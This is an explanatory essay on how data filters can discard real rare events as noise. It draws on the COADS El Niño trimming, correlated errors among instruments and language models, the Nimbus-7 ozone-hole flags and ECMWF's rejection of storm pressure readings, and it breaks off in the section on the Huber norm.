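# Can AI-mediated observation suppress rare true events as noise?

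## How a filter can mistake a real event for noise

Most of what people know about distant or invisible things reaches them through an observation pipeline, the chain of instruments and software between an event and the person who reads about it. Nearly every pipeline has a filter, a step that removes, alters or leaves out data, or down-weights it (gives it less influence without discarding it). Filters are necessary because thermometers break, clerks mistype and transmissions lose digits, and an archive that accepted all these errors would be useless for most purposes. But a filter that classifies almost every strange reading correctly can still mistake a real and important event for noise.

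The US National Climatic Data Center runs a good filter on its worldwide archive of daily weather records. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes the filter's 19 automatic tests, which mark 3.6 million of more than 1.5 billion values as errors. When the team inspected samples by hand, only 1–2% of the marks were mistakes. Even that low rate implies that between 36,000 and 72,000 plausible readings carry an error mark. Tests for internal contradictions, such as a daily maximum below the daily minimum, make most of the marks and are almost never wrong. Tests for extreme values and for disagreement with neighbouring stations are wrong roughly one time in ten, so the filter is least reliable on unusual weather.

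A true anomaly is a real event or correct reading that lies far from the pipeline's prior, which is what it expects before it takes the new data into account. An artefact is a false reading that comes from the instrument, the transmission or the software. The two can look the same when they arrive. CMAR's *QC Overview* explains that QARTOD, the US standard for ocean data, has a single flag for readings that are "suspect" and readings that are "of high interest". A flag sets a reading aside without deleting it. Suppression is the loss of a true anomaly from what people see. The ozone hole over Antarctica is the famous near miss, since software flagged the low satellite readings as suspect although they were real.

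### Four ways to lose a true anomaly

Hard rejection is the bluntest method because a reading past some threshold has no influence at all. The Comprehensive Ocean-Atmosphere Data Set (COADS), a collection of marine measurements going back to 1854, used to work this way. For each calendar month and each two-degree square of ocean, its compilers took the median of the 1950–79 readings and dropped anything more than 3.5 standard deviations away. The El Niño of 1982–83 was the strongest warming of the tropical Pacific that century up to that point. Wolter's *Sifting out Erroneous Observations in COADS* found that in February 1983 the rule wrongly dropped 32.7% of the sea temperatures from the eastern equatorial Pacific. Obvious coding errors made up only about 2.7% of the readings, so the rule discarded around twelve good readings for each bad one. Some squares where only a ship or two had passed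 that month lost all their readings. The raw record, meaning the data before any filtering, survived, so Wolter could redo the averages and see the difference.

A filter can also keep a reading but pull it towards the usual values. Winsorization, one of the replacements Wolter considered, resets every value in the top quarter of a month's readings to the value at the edge of that quarter, and does the same at the bottom. Because this leaves less extreme values instead of gaps, a reader has little reason to check the original, which survives only if somebody stored the input with the output. Learned systems can err in the same direction. In *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026), a reconstruction system named Marmot seldom reported extreme winds where there were none, but it missed many high winds that stations had measured.

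The worst case is a filter that discards data before they are recorded. The Ocean Observatories Initiative's *Quality Control* page lists several tests that flag a doubtful point but leave it in place, while a point that fails the format check never enters the archive. Most such points are surely garbage, but without a raw record, nobody can later recover a good one or take a sample to estimate how many were good.

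The last way a filter can lose a real event is by leaving it out of a summary, which may be an average, a vote or a paragraph of text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 language models and took the majority answer. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right for only 84.3%. The best single model was right for 90.5%. In this kind of loss, the full raw record usually survives, but people read the summary instead.

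An archive that keeps everything it receives can still lack values that an earlier filter removed. *HadISD*, a global database of weather-station reports, flags values rather than deleting them, but Dunn et al. warn that many of the data providers had already run manual checks before passing on their "raw" data.

### What one strange reading is worth

Whether to believe a strange reading depends on how often the event really happens and how often a fault imitates it. Bayes' rule puts the two together. Write $E$ for the event and $R$ for the reading:

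$$P(E \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(R \mid E)\,P(E) + P(R \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

Suppose the event occurs once in 100,000 observations and the instrument always registers it, while a fault produces the same reading once in 1,000 observations. Ten million observations then produce about 100 real readings and 10,000 false ones, so any one of these readings has about a 1% chance (100/10,100) of being real.

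Rejecting a single reading like this is reasonable, and a careful person with the same two rates would reject it too. But a filter that rejects every such reading removes all the real events among them, even though it is right 99 times in 100.

A second instrument helps distinguish real events from faults, provided its faults are independent of the first one's. If each instrument produces the false reading once in 1,000 observations, both will produce it once in a million, or ten times in the ten million observations. Both also record the 100 real events, so when both show the reading, the probability that it is real is 100/110, about 91%.

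A filter gets this benefit only if it considers the readings together. In February 1983 about a third of the readings from the eastern equatorial Pacific were too warm for the COADS rule. They corroborated one another, but the rule compared each one separately with the limits from 1950–79. *Global Historical Climatology Network (GHCN) Quality Control of Monthly Temperature Data* (Peterson, Vose and colleagues, 1998) describes a better procedure, which treated a monthly temperature more than 2.5 standard deviations from the station's norm as suspect, then used nearby stations to decide whether to clear it. If the whole region had an exceptionally cold month, the nearby stations would also record it, and the suspect reading would be cleared.

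Neighbouring stations can confirm an event only if it is wide enough to reach them. Violent local winds are common in mountainous country, and a station in the next valley may record nothing unusual. *WIND-Bench* (2026) tries to distinguish such winds from sensor errors by tracking how far each station normally departs from a reference forecast.

### When the second opinion shares the first one's mistake

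Independence did all the work in that example, and it is fragile. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two language models that judge the same claims, but it holds for any pair of yes-or-no errors. When both err at the same rate $q$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, it comes down to

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = q^2 + \rho\,q\,(1-q)$$

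When errors are rare the first term is tiny, so even a slight correlation swamps it. With the two instruments from above:

| Correlation between faults | Double faults in ten million observations | Probability that an agreed reading is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 110 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 1,009 | 9% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% |

A correlation of one in a hundred, which few engineers would ever notice, is enough to turn near-certainty into a coin toss.

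Peterson and colleagues found a shared fault of this kind. Occasionally a country would transmit a month of reports with the decimal point in the wrong place at all its stations, so every neighbouring station showed the same error. They therefore rejected any value beyond five standard deviations, even if neighbouring stations showed similar values. This rule removes the misplaced decimal points, but it would also remove a real event of the same size.

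When one AI model checks another, the measured correlations between their errors are far higher than anything in the middle of that table. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing two models from different families instead of the same family lowered this correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one of their methods. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Judging claims is a different task from reading an instrument, but if the two instruments had faults correlated at 0.26, agreement would raise the 1% only to about 4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. The Colombian vote failed because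 models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Classifiers that share the same assumptions can all miss the same real event. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) used early alerts from the Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, to check lists of possible RR Lyrae, a type of pulsating star. It reports a genuine RR Lyrae that all three available classifications had missed. If all three classifiers expect much the same light from such a star, their three rejections are little stronger as evidence than one.

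### The cost of a miss

What to do with a reading depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the odds. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. The refusal is rational because a fraud would cost the bank much more than annoying a customer.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a filter. Let a miss be the rejection of a true anomaly and a false alarm the acceptance of an artefact, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Keeping a reading that is real with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Keeping is the better choice whenever $p$ is at least

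$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

So the lone reading with a 1% chance of being real should be kept if a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is reasonable when a false alarm takes someone only a few minutes to check. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, so they in effect use a threshold of 0.5, which treats both mistakes as equally bad. Scikit-learn, a widely used software library, also uses 0.5 by default, though its documentation says this is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

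When a filter discards real readings, it can cause errors in later research that the people who set the threshold never see. Hoerling and Kumar (1997), in *Origins of extreme climate states during the 1982-83 ENSO Winter*, described one such case. Many groups had run climate models on sea temperatures for that winter, and the models had failed to reproduce its weather across the Pacific and North America. The failure came largely from the temperature data, though for years it had looked like a puzzle about the atmosphere. A data filter had discarded at least 30% of the tropical Pacific readings, and the eastern equatorial water had been 1.5°C warmer than first estimated. With corrected temperatures, the same kind of model reproduced most of the observed pattern.

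Sometimes a wider threshold keeps more real observations without letting in noticeably more errors. Wolter (1997), in *Trimming problems and remedies in COADS*, reports that widening the limits by almost 30% cut the number of good observations wrongly rejected by more than half, with no noticeable rise in bad data. More often, keeping more real events also means accepting more errors. Durre, Menne and Vose (2008), in *Strategies for Evaluating Quality Assurance Procedures*, examined a test for suspicious daily rainfall. The test divides each day's total by a heavy day's rain for that station and season (the 95th percentile). They drew ten values at random from each band of ratios and checked them against neighbouring stations and other records. All the sampled values with ratios above 15 were errors, but half of those between 8 and 9 were valid, as were 80% of those between 6 and 7. The 488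 mm that fell on Benevides, Texas, as Hurricane Fern came ashore in 1971 had a ratio of 8.7. By their estimates, raising the threshold from 6 to 9 would keep about 560 real downpours and let through about 230 errors. These figures are rough because the samples were small, but anyone who sets the threshold is making a similar trade-off between losing real events and admitting errors, even if they don't realise it.

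Overall accuracy doesn't show how a filter trades missed events against false alarms. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued trial forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. He caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts G. K. Gilbert's reply that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%, even though it would have missed every tornado. Later that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a formula for the average profit per prediction, which includes the cost of each kind of mistake.

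Modern filters can fail in the same way. A filter that rejects every strange reading in the ten-million example is 99.999% accurate but misses all 100 real events. Elkan describes a standard decision-tree program that, when all classes but one are rare, often prunes itself down to a single rule that assigns everything to the common class. *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (2025) reports that learned classifiers separate real telescope alerts from bogus ones with more than 99% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how well they perform on a kind of object that hardly ever appears.

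### Written limits and learned priors

The COADS rule was a bad prior, but anyone could inspect it. Its limits came from 1950–79 data and lay at 3.5 standard deviations, so a reader could work out which temperatures they excluded and object. The daily weather archive also publishes its limits, and its coarsest test flags any temperature below −89.4°C or above 57.7°C. The Ocean Observatories Initiative publishes its threshold tables and the code that calculates them.

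A learned prior has no such table. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, studied neural networks that remove noise from photographs. Nobody tells such a network what a photograph looks like. Its prior comes out of the training images, the design of the network, the training objective and the optimisation procedure, all mixed together. They start from an old statistical result: for a noisy image $y$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

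$$\hat{x}(y) = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla_y \log p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability density of noisy images. The second term is a step uphill, towards images that are more probable, and for a given slope the step is longer when there is more noise. That is alteration towards the usual, written as an equation.

If true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one, and the noise has the same spread, the formula halves every reading. A reading of 0.4 becomes 0.2, which hardly matters, but a reading of 6 becomes 3. No other estimate does better on average if the world does follow that curve. If the world also contains a rare event that the curve leaves out, the estimate is badly wrong about that event but still excellent about nearly everything else.

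Anyone can work out in advance what the formula will do to one number with a bell curve, but nobody can do this for a network trained on photographs, because its prior $p$ exists only as the joint effect of the network's weights. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli found a way to draw sample images from this implicit prior, which gives an idea of what kinds of images are likely under it. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) retrains a denoiser so that its prior serves other tasks, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. Neither method lists what the prior excludes. Finding that out requires feeding the network unusual inputs whose true content is known and comparing the outputs with that content, and the results cover only the inputs tested.

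## Satellite ozone data over Antarctica, 1983 to 1986

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that can harm living things. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 30%. Nobody had expected a loss of that size. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, a US National Academy of Sciences evaluation had suggested three years earlier that global ozone might fall by 5–9% in 100 years.

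The news was awkward for NASA, whose Nimbus-7 satellite had measured ozone around the globe since 1978. An explanation soon spread that NASA's software had thrown the low readings away. The mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim heard a version in which "robust" statistical methods, which limit the influence of extreme values, had suppressed them. He recounts in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) that a German newspaper printed a similar story in 1987. Teachers still use the story as a lesson. In the Lawrence Hall of Science school text *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA's scientists program their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and students have to say what advice they would give the scientists.

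Pukelsheim wrote to NASA, and in 1990 Richard McPeters, the head of its Ozone Processing Team, replied that the story was a myth. He wrote that it began when a colleague who was not directly involved in the processing gave a wrong answer on the television programme NOVA. By his account, the software flagged low readings instead of deleting them, the team noticed the flags in July 1984, and wrong readings from a ground station then made them doubt their own data. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives a fuller account along the same lines. Both men were defending their own team, so the technical guides to the software that NASA printed in 1982, before the hole was discovered, are useful evidence.

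### How the satellite measured ozone

Nimbus-7 carried two instruments that measured ozone from reflected sunlight. The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) swept a mirror from side to side, took 35 readings every eight seconds and covered the globe daily. The Solar Backscatter Ultraviolet instrument (SBUV) looked only straight down, but it could also estimate the amount of ozone at each height. Both reported total ozone in Dobson units. One unit is the amount of ozone that would form a pure layer 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure, so a typical total of 300 units would form a layer 3 mm thick.

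Fleig, Klenk and colleagues (1982), in *User’s Guide for the Total-Ozone Mapping Spectrometer*, describe the calculation. Ultraviolet sunlight passes down through the ozone layer, bounces off the denser air and the ground below, and crosses the ozone again on its way up to the satellite. The more ozone there is, the less light returns. For each wavelength $\lambda$ the software compared the returning light $I$ with the incoming sunlight $F$:

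$$N_\lambda = -100\,\log_{10}\frac{I_\lambda}{F_\lambda}$$

It then subtracted the value at 331.2 nanometres from the value at 312.5. Ozone absorbs about ten times as strongly at the shorter wavelength, so the difference grows with the amount of ozone. A bright cloud affects both wavelengths similarly, so its effect mostly cancels out.

Turning that difference into an amount of ozone took some assumptions, because the light also depends on how the ozone is spread over different heights. Bhartia and McPeters explain that Carleton Mateer, who helped devise the method in the 1960s, had found such calculations inherently unstable without outside knowledge. The team supplied this knowledge as 21 standard profiles, typical curves of ozone against height that came largely from balloon measurements. Ten were for high latitudes and ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units in steps of 50. For every profile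 the team had worked out in advance what the satellite ought to see. The software found the two neighbouring profiles whose expected values, $N_j$ and $N_{j+1}$, lay on either side of the measured one, and drew a straight line between them:

$$\Omega = \Omega_j + 50\,\frac{N_{\text{measured}} - N_j}{N_{j+1} - N_j}$$

where $\Omega_j$ is the ozone in the lower profile and $\Omega$ is the estimate.

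These profiles were the algorithm's prior, and none of them went below 200 units. The software extrapolated linearly from them down to 180. Below that, it gave the sample flag 9, the worst quality grade, and wrote −999 in place of the ozone value. This is why some accounts give the limit as 200 and others as 180. Having a limit was sound because, as Gavin Schmidt (2017) points out in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, a large departure from the standard profiles can have several causes, and the method had no reliable way to choose among them.

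McPeters's claim that the software never threw data away is true of the light measurements, which stayed on the tape next to the flag. But −999 replaced the calculated ozone value, and Fleig and colleagues told users that samples with flags 4 to 9 were "unusable". If the 1983 tapes used the same format as the first year's, a scientist who read only the ozone values would have found a gap where the hole was. The popular story is roughly right about what that scientist would have seen, but wrong that the missing values could not be recovered.

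The same flag also kept SBUV's software from estimating the ozone at each height. *User’s Guide for the Solar Backscattered Ultraviolet (SBUV) Instrument First-Year Ozone-S Data* (Fleig, Klenk and colleagues, 1982) explains that the software did not attempt this estimate without a valid total. The estimate also relied on a much stronger prior, which treated the southern seasons as the northern ones shifted by half a year. Adding up the guide's coefficients for 80° south on 1 October gives about 500 Dobson units, more than twice what the satellite measured there in 1983. The Antarctic loss was in the lower stratosphere, where SBUV's measurements gave the least information. Below about 22 to 26 km, its estimates depended more on statistics of this kind than on the light it measured.

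### From the first odd readings to the first map

The ozone team had already had trouble with Antarctic data. In the winter of 1978, Thomas Kleespies, a programmer in his first job, mapped where the algorithm then in use had failed on data collected in 1970–71 by an earlier satellite, Nimbus-4. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls that one kind of failure was an ozone value below about 200 units, and that most of the failures were over the Antarctic. The senior scientists argued about this for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion.

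Kleespies now sees his map as an early sign that ozone was being destroyed. The dates make this doubtful, since UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* dates the start of the decline at Halley to the late 1970s. Bhartia and McPeters say only that nobody could tell whether the lowest Nimbus-4 values were measurement errors or a real effect. Still, the team had a map of the region where a lower limit was most likely to matter five years before ozone in the hole fell below the 180-unit limit.

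Meanwhile, in Cambridge, Shanklin was working through a backlog of handwritten readings from the British stations. He told Norton (1999), in *Jon Shanklin*, that the October values looked low to him but that Farman at first discounted them because spring ozone varied so much from year to year. Farman thought a real change would show up more clearly in autumn. The British data were therefore also filtered, in this case by an experienced scientist's judgment. The British also suspected their equipment. During the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin ran a new instrument next to the old one at Halley for two weeks, and the two agreed.

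On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to Harry Bloxom at NASA's Wallops Island centre, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellite data confirmed them. Wallops flew balloons and rockets, while another NASA centre, Goddard, ran the satellite instruments. Someone at Wallops forwarded the letter to a colleague who measured ozone there, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that this colleague contacted Goddard. In a comment below Schmidt's article, Shanklin says he had also written to the Satellite Ozone Analysis Centre, which used to send him the times of satellite passes over his stations, but got no reply.

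A better-addressed letter would not have brought a quick answer, because nobody at NASA had processed the October data yet. Processing ran nearly nine months behind, since computers were slow and there were no digital links to carry the data. Bhartia and McPeters date the processing of the October data to June 1984, McPeters gave July in a 1990 letter, and Schmidt gives August. The disagreement matters little because all three dates fall well before Farman's paper.

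When the data did arrive, the number of flags for low ozone jumped. The team first blamed the instrument or the satellite, with good reason. Nimbus-7 was designed to last a year and was now five years old, and contamination had damaged the optics of both instruments within a year of launch. SBUV later produced the kind of false alarm the team feared. According to Stolarski's *History of the study of atmospheric ozone*, Donald Heath, the scientist in charge of SBUV, reported a rapid downward trend in ozone, which a panel of about 30 scientists attributed mainly to the instrument's decay in orbit. In 1984, though, the team soon ruled out a malfunction and looked for a measurement from the ground.

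Scientists checking the satellite data found a ground measurement from the Amundsen-Scott station at the South Pole, which had a Dobson spectrophotometer, the standard ground instrument for ozone. The station's published value for October 1983 was about 300 Dobson units, while the satellite had measured less than 180. The published value was wrong. According to McPeters's letter in the IMS Bulletin, the station's scientists reported in 1986 that the operators had used the wrong wavelengths that season and that nobody could correct the results.

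The false ground reading was worse than having no ground data. As Bayes' rule shows, a doubtful reading becomes more credible when a second, independent instrument agrees with it, but here the second reading was wrong, and it was especially misleading because it was the number everyone expected. No range check would have caught it, since 300 units is an ordinary value. It went into the archive as normal, while the team spent months scrutinizing the satellite's strange values.

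Two Antarctic stations had better readings. Halley's would have supported the satellite data, but the British did not send them to the Canadian archive that NASA relied on. At Japan's Syowa station, Shigeru Chubachi measured low ozone in 1982 and presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to Martin Heimann, another commenter on Schmidt's article, people at the conference told Chubachi to go back and check his calibration.

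In October 1984 the South Pole station sent data directly to the NASA team, and this time the data confirmed the satellite measurements. Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that by December the team was highly confident that the effect was real. That month they submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague. Shanklin had written his first full draft in November, so the two groups reached the same conclusion within weeks of each other. The British paper appeared in *Nature* in May 1985. Bhartia showed the first satellite map of the hole, for 1 October 1983, in Prague that August.

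### Whether anyone read the flags

A reader posted excerpts from Farman's British Library interview below Schmidt's article. In them, Farman says that NASA's software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and that nobody knew, because someone had forgotten to program a message to report how much it had set aside. Bhartia and McPeters say instead that data managers found the problem "within hours" and that the team analysed it within days.

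The two versions conflict less than they seem to. "Within hours" can only mean within hours of processing, which happened at least eight months after the measurements, so Farman was right that nobody was looking during those months.

The 1982 guide contradicts Farman about the forgotten message. The software wrote how many samples had received each flag at the end of each orbit's file, with a separate count for ozone out of range, and wrote the totals at the end of each tape. If the team kept that format for the 1983 data, it already included the warning Farman wished for. The abstract also rules out the popular story's claim that NASA looked only after reading his paper, because its title refers to anomalously small ozone in October of both 1983 and 1984.

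The guide doesn't show, however, that anyone read the counts on the tapes within hours. That claim relies on what two participants remembered 34 years later. McPeters had already described the sudden increase in flags in a 1990 account, and Norton's research for the interviews also led him to July 1984, so the broad claim is believable even though the exact timing can't be proved. The evidence for the 70% figure is weaker, because Farman did not work at NASA and none of the participants quotes the counts from the tapes.

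Farman's 70% makes sense only as a share of the samples from the Antarctic region. UKRI gives the size of the hole as 20 million square kilometres, about 4% of the Earth's surface. The satellite passed close to the pole on every orbit, so the hole's share of all samples would have been higher than 4%, but nowhere near 70%. The counts on the tapes combined all latitudes, so an almost complete loss over Antarctica would have appeared as a modest rise in the worldwide count. A map of failures like the one Kleespies drew in 1978 would have made the pattern much harder to overlook.

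Norton pointed out to Shanklin that the decline is also visible in satellite data from before 1983, but NASA did not spot it then. The 180-unit limit can't be the reason, because by McPeters's account ozone in the hole first fell below it in 1983. The earlier low values passed the range check and were archived as good data. Shanklin guessed that people who process observations as they arrive seldom compare them with those from ten years before. Bhartia and McPeters largely agree. They said values of 200 units had appeared over Antarctica since 1970, so another one surprised nobody, but the steady fall in Farman's paper did. A check applied to each reading separately can't detect a decline that stays within its limits. Someone had to compare October readings from different years, and Shanklin was the first to plot them.

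### Where the time went

Twenty-two months passed between the satellite's measurements and the map in Prague. The participants' dates allow a rough division.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Data wait for processing | October 1983 to June–August 1984 | 8–10 |
| Team lacks trustworthy ground data | June–August to October 1984 | 2–4 |
| Team completes its checks and writes the abstract | October to December 1984 | 2 |
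| Abstract waits for the conference | December 1984 to August 1985 | 8 |

The range limit has no row of its own because no account mentions a separate wait caused by it. The limit removed the lowest ozone values from the finished product, and the team had to work around it before they could draw a map. But the jump in flags also alerted them to the low values. If the software had reported 150 units without flagging it, people might have taken longer to notice.

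The false South Pole values delayed NASA by a few months at most. McPeters in 1990 called them largely responsible for NASA's failure to report the hole first, and that may well be true, since the British paper appeared only three months before the Prague talk. But they do not account for most of the delay, because the two longest waits were for computers and for a conference date. If NASA had submitted a journal paper instead of the conference abstract, it might have published at the same time as the British or earlier.

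Poor communication probably contributed most to the delay, though its effect is harder to measure in months. According to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, the British hesitated to publish partly because nobody had reported low ozone from satellites. Meanwhile, NASA was looking for a ground station that agreed with its satellite's low readings. Schmidt concludes that the case is about isolated researchers and bad communication, not simply overconfidence in algorithms. He is right about the delay, but the algorithm's handling of the data was still partly at fault, because a scientist outside the team who obtained the tapes could not have seen the centre of the hole without redoing the calculation.

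### What the stored measurements made possible

The team could redo it because the light measurements were still on the tapes. What they lacked was a profile for so little ozone, so they made some by extending the existing ones in a straight line. For a column of $\Omega$ units, below 200, the amount of ozone at height $z$ became

$$p_{\Omega}(z) = p_{200}(z) - \frac{200-\Omega}{50}\,\bigl(p_{250}(z) - p_{200}(z)\bigr)$$

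For 150 units, this means subtracting the difference between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles from the 200-unit profile at each height. The fix was crude, and balloon flights later showed that the resulting profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere. But when Bhartia and McPeters compared the Prague map with one made later for the same day using correct profiles, the basic pattern was the same.

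If the software had discarded the light measurements along with the ozone values, the deepest part of the October 1983 hole would be permanently missing from the data. Because the software kept the light measurements, the team could compare two ozone maps for 3 October, four years apart. Ozone had dropped sharply over Antarctica but showed no discernible change at lower latitudes. That contrast is hard to explain by a worn-out instrument, which should have affected the lower-latitude readings too.

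Measurements at Halley showed that ozone was falling above one station, but only the satellite could show how far the loss extended. Stolarski notes in *Nimbus 7 SBUV/TOMS Measurements of the Springtime Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the hole had clear edges and looked much like the polar vortex, the ring of winds that circles Antarctica in winter. These features limited the possible explanations when scientists were still considering chlorine from industrial gases, rising air and the solar cycle. A satellite map also reached the public after the chemist Sherwood Rowland borrowed a copy and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November 1985.

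In August 1986 Stolarski and colleagues published the full analysis, after reprocessing the satellite data with additional profiles for low ozone. Schmidt points out that the analysis agreed with the values below 200 units that Shanklin's colleagues had measured at Halley in October 1983. The South Pole station had reported 300 for the same month.

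## Storm observations rejected by weather forecasting systems

The ozone software compared every reading with the same fixed range. Weather centres apply a stricter test and compare each observation with a forecast for that place and hour. This catches errors that a fixed range would miss, because a pressure of 985 hectopascals is ordinary in a winter storm but very odd on a calm day. But when the forecast has missed a storm, correct readings from that storm look like errors.

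### How observations correct a forecast

A computer forecast has to start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Observations leave large parts of the globe uncovered, so a weather centre takes a short forecast from its previous run, 6 to 12 hours long, and corrects it with the observations that have arrived since. Meteorologists call this data assimilation, the short forecast the background, and the corrected version the analysis. The next forecast starts from the analysis and provides the next background, so both information and errors pass from one cycle to the next.

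For one quantity at one place, Holm (2014), in *Variational Quality Control*, a training lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the correction as

$$x_a = x_b + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_b)$$

where $x_b$ is the background, $y$ the observation, $x_a$ the analysis, and $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ the typical errors of background and observation. For an automatic pressure gauge both errors are around 0.5 hPa, so the fraction is one half. A background of 1,000 hPa and a reading of 999 then give an analysis of 999.5. But the fraction stays the same however strange the reading is. If someone mistypes 999 as 899, the analysis drops to 949.5, and the next forecast begins with a monstrous storm that doesn't exist.

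ECMWF therefore runs several filters. It keeps a blacklist of stations with a record of bad data and ignores their reports. Then comes the background check, a hard rejection of any reading for which

$$|y - x_b| > k\,\sqrt{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

*On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) reports that $k$ used to be about 5 and that the check typically rejected a surface pressure more than about 4 hPa from the background. An earlier article, *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010), put the limit at about 6 hPa. Either limit is tight for a storm, since a poor forecast can easily miss the central pressure of a deep low by more than that.

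The background is this pipeline's prior, and $\sigma_b$ is its likely error. If $\sigma_b$ grew in stormy weather, the limit would widen when it needed to. In the 1990s, though, forecasting centres mostly used values of $\sigma_b$ averaged over long periods and large areas. *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control* (Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues, 2000) points out that a check built on such averages tends to enforce them, because it rejects readings whenever the weather is more variable than usual.

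### Two storms in December 1999

The storm Lothar crossed France into Germany on 26 December 1999, and the storm Martin reached the French coast on the evening of the 27th. Both did serious damage. France and Germany had dense networks of good weather stations, and neighbouring stations recorded similar pressures, so the observations were about as good as a forecaster could hope for.

According to Dee and colleagues, many models had predicted the storms several days ahead but then failed to predict them in later, shorter forecasts, which served as the background. Météo-France had reasonably good forecasts from days before, but when Martin came ashore, the latest background was so bad that a simple check against it excluded a large number of crucial surface readings. Without those readings, the analysis stayed close to the bad forecast, and the next forecast started from that analysis.

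ERA-Interim is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather for which ECMWF ran one version of its assimilation system over decades of stored observations. At 18:00 UTC on 27 December, its background check rejected most of the pressure readings near Martin's centre. An analysis by hand found that all the French readings were correct. The lowest was 963.5 hPa, and Holm notes that neighbouring stations supported it. ERA-Interim had about 977 hPa at that station, 13.5 hPa too high, and put the storm's centre too far east.

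As in COADS during the 1982–83 El Niño, the check tested each reading separately, so it ignored the agreement among the French stations. As with the ozone tapes, the archive still held the rejected readings, which let ECMWF rerun the same storms with a different filter.

### From near-zero weight to partial weight

Readings that passed the background check met a second filter inside the correction itself. Until 2009 it followed a rule called "Gaussian plus flat". The rule assumes that each reading is either good, with errors that follow a bell curve $N$, or a gross error that could equally well have landed anywhere in a range of width $2d$. If a fraction $A$ of readings are gross errors, the probability density of a reading is

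$$p(y) = (1-A)\,N(y) + \frac{A}{2d}$$

Bayes' rule turns this into a weight, which is the probability that the reading is a good one:

$$W = \frac{(1-A)\,N(y)}{(1-A)\,N(y) + A/2d}$$

Suppose one reading in a hundred is a gross error and the range is ten standard deviations wide. A reading two standard deviations from the background then gets a weight of 0.98, one at four gets 0.12, and one at five gets about 0.001. The reading at five is still technically included, but it has no practical influence. This is sound if such a distant reading really has nothing to do with the weather.

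Tavolato and Isaksen tested that assumption on 18 months of differences between observations and backgrounds. If gross errors were common, the counts of large differences should level off at the edges of the distribution. For almost every type of instrument, the counts kept falling roughly exponentially. One of the few flat tails came from Chinese aircraft, which for three months in 2007 reported temperatures above freezing with a minus sign. Tavolato and Isaksen suggest that automatic stations seldom swap digits the way people do, and that a broken station is easy to blacklist because all its reports are wrong. So most of the remaining readings that were far from the background probably contained some information about the weather.

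These differences between observations and forecasts combine the errors of both, so they can't show which was wrong. This hardly weakens the case against the old rule, because when a forecast misses a storm, correct readings fall in the tail of the distribution, and these are the readings most needed to correct the forecast.

ECMWF replaced the rule with the Huber norm, which the statistician Peter Huber had devised decades earlier. Let $x$ be the distance from the background in units of the observation error. The penalty for leaving a reading that far from the analysis is

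$$\rho(x) = \begin{cases} x^2 & \text{if } |x| \le c \\ 2c|x| - c^2 & \text{if } |x| > c \end{cases}$$

Up to the transition point $c$ this is the ordinary squared penalty that goes with a bell curve. Beyond $c$ it grows in a straight line. The weight is the ratio of this penalty to the squared one, so with $c = 1$ a reading more than one standard deviation away has the weight

$$W = \frac{2|x| - 1}{x^2}$$

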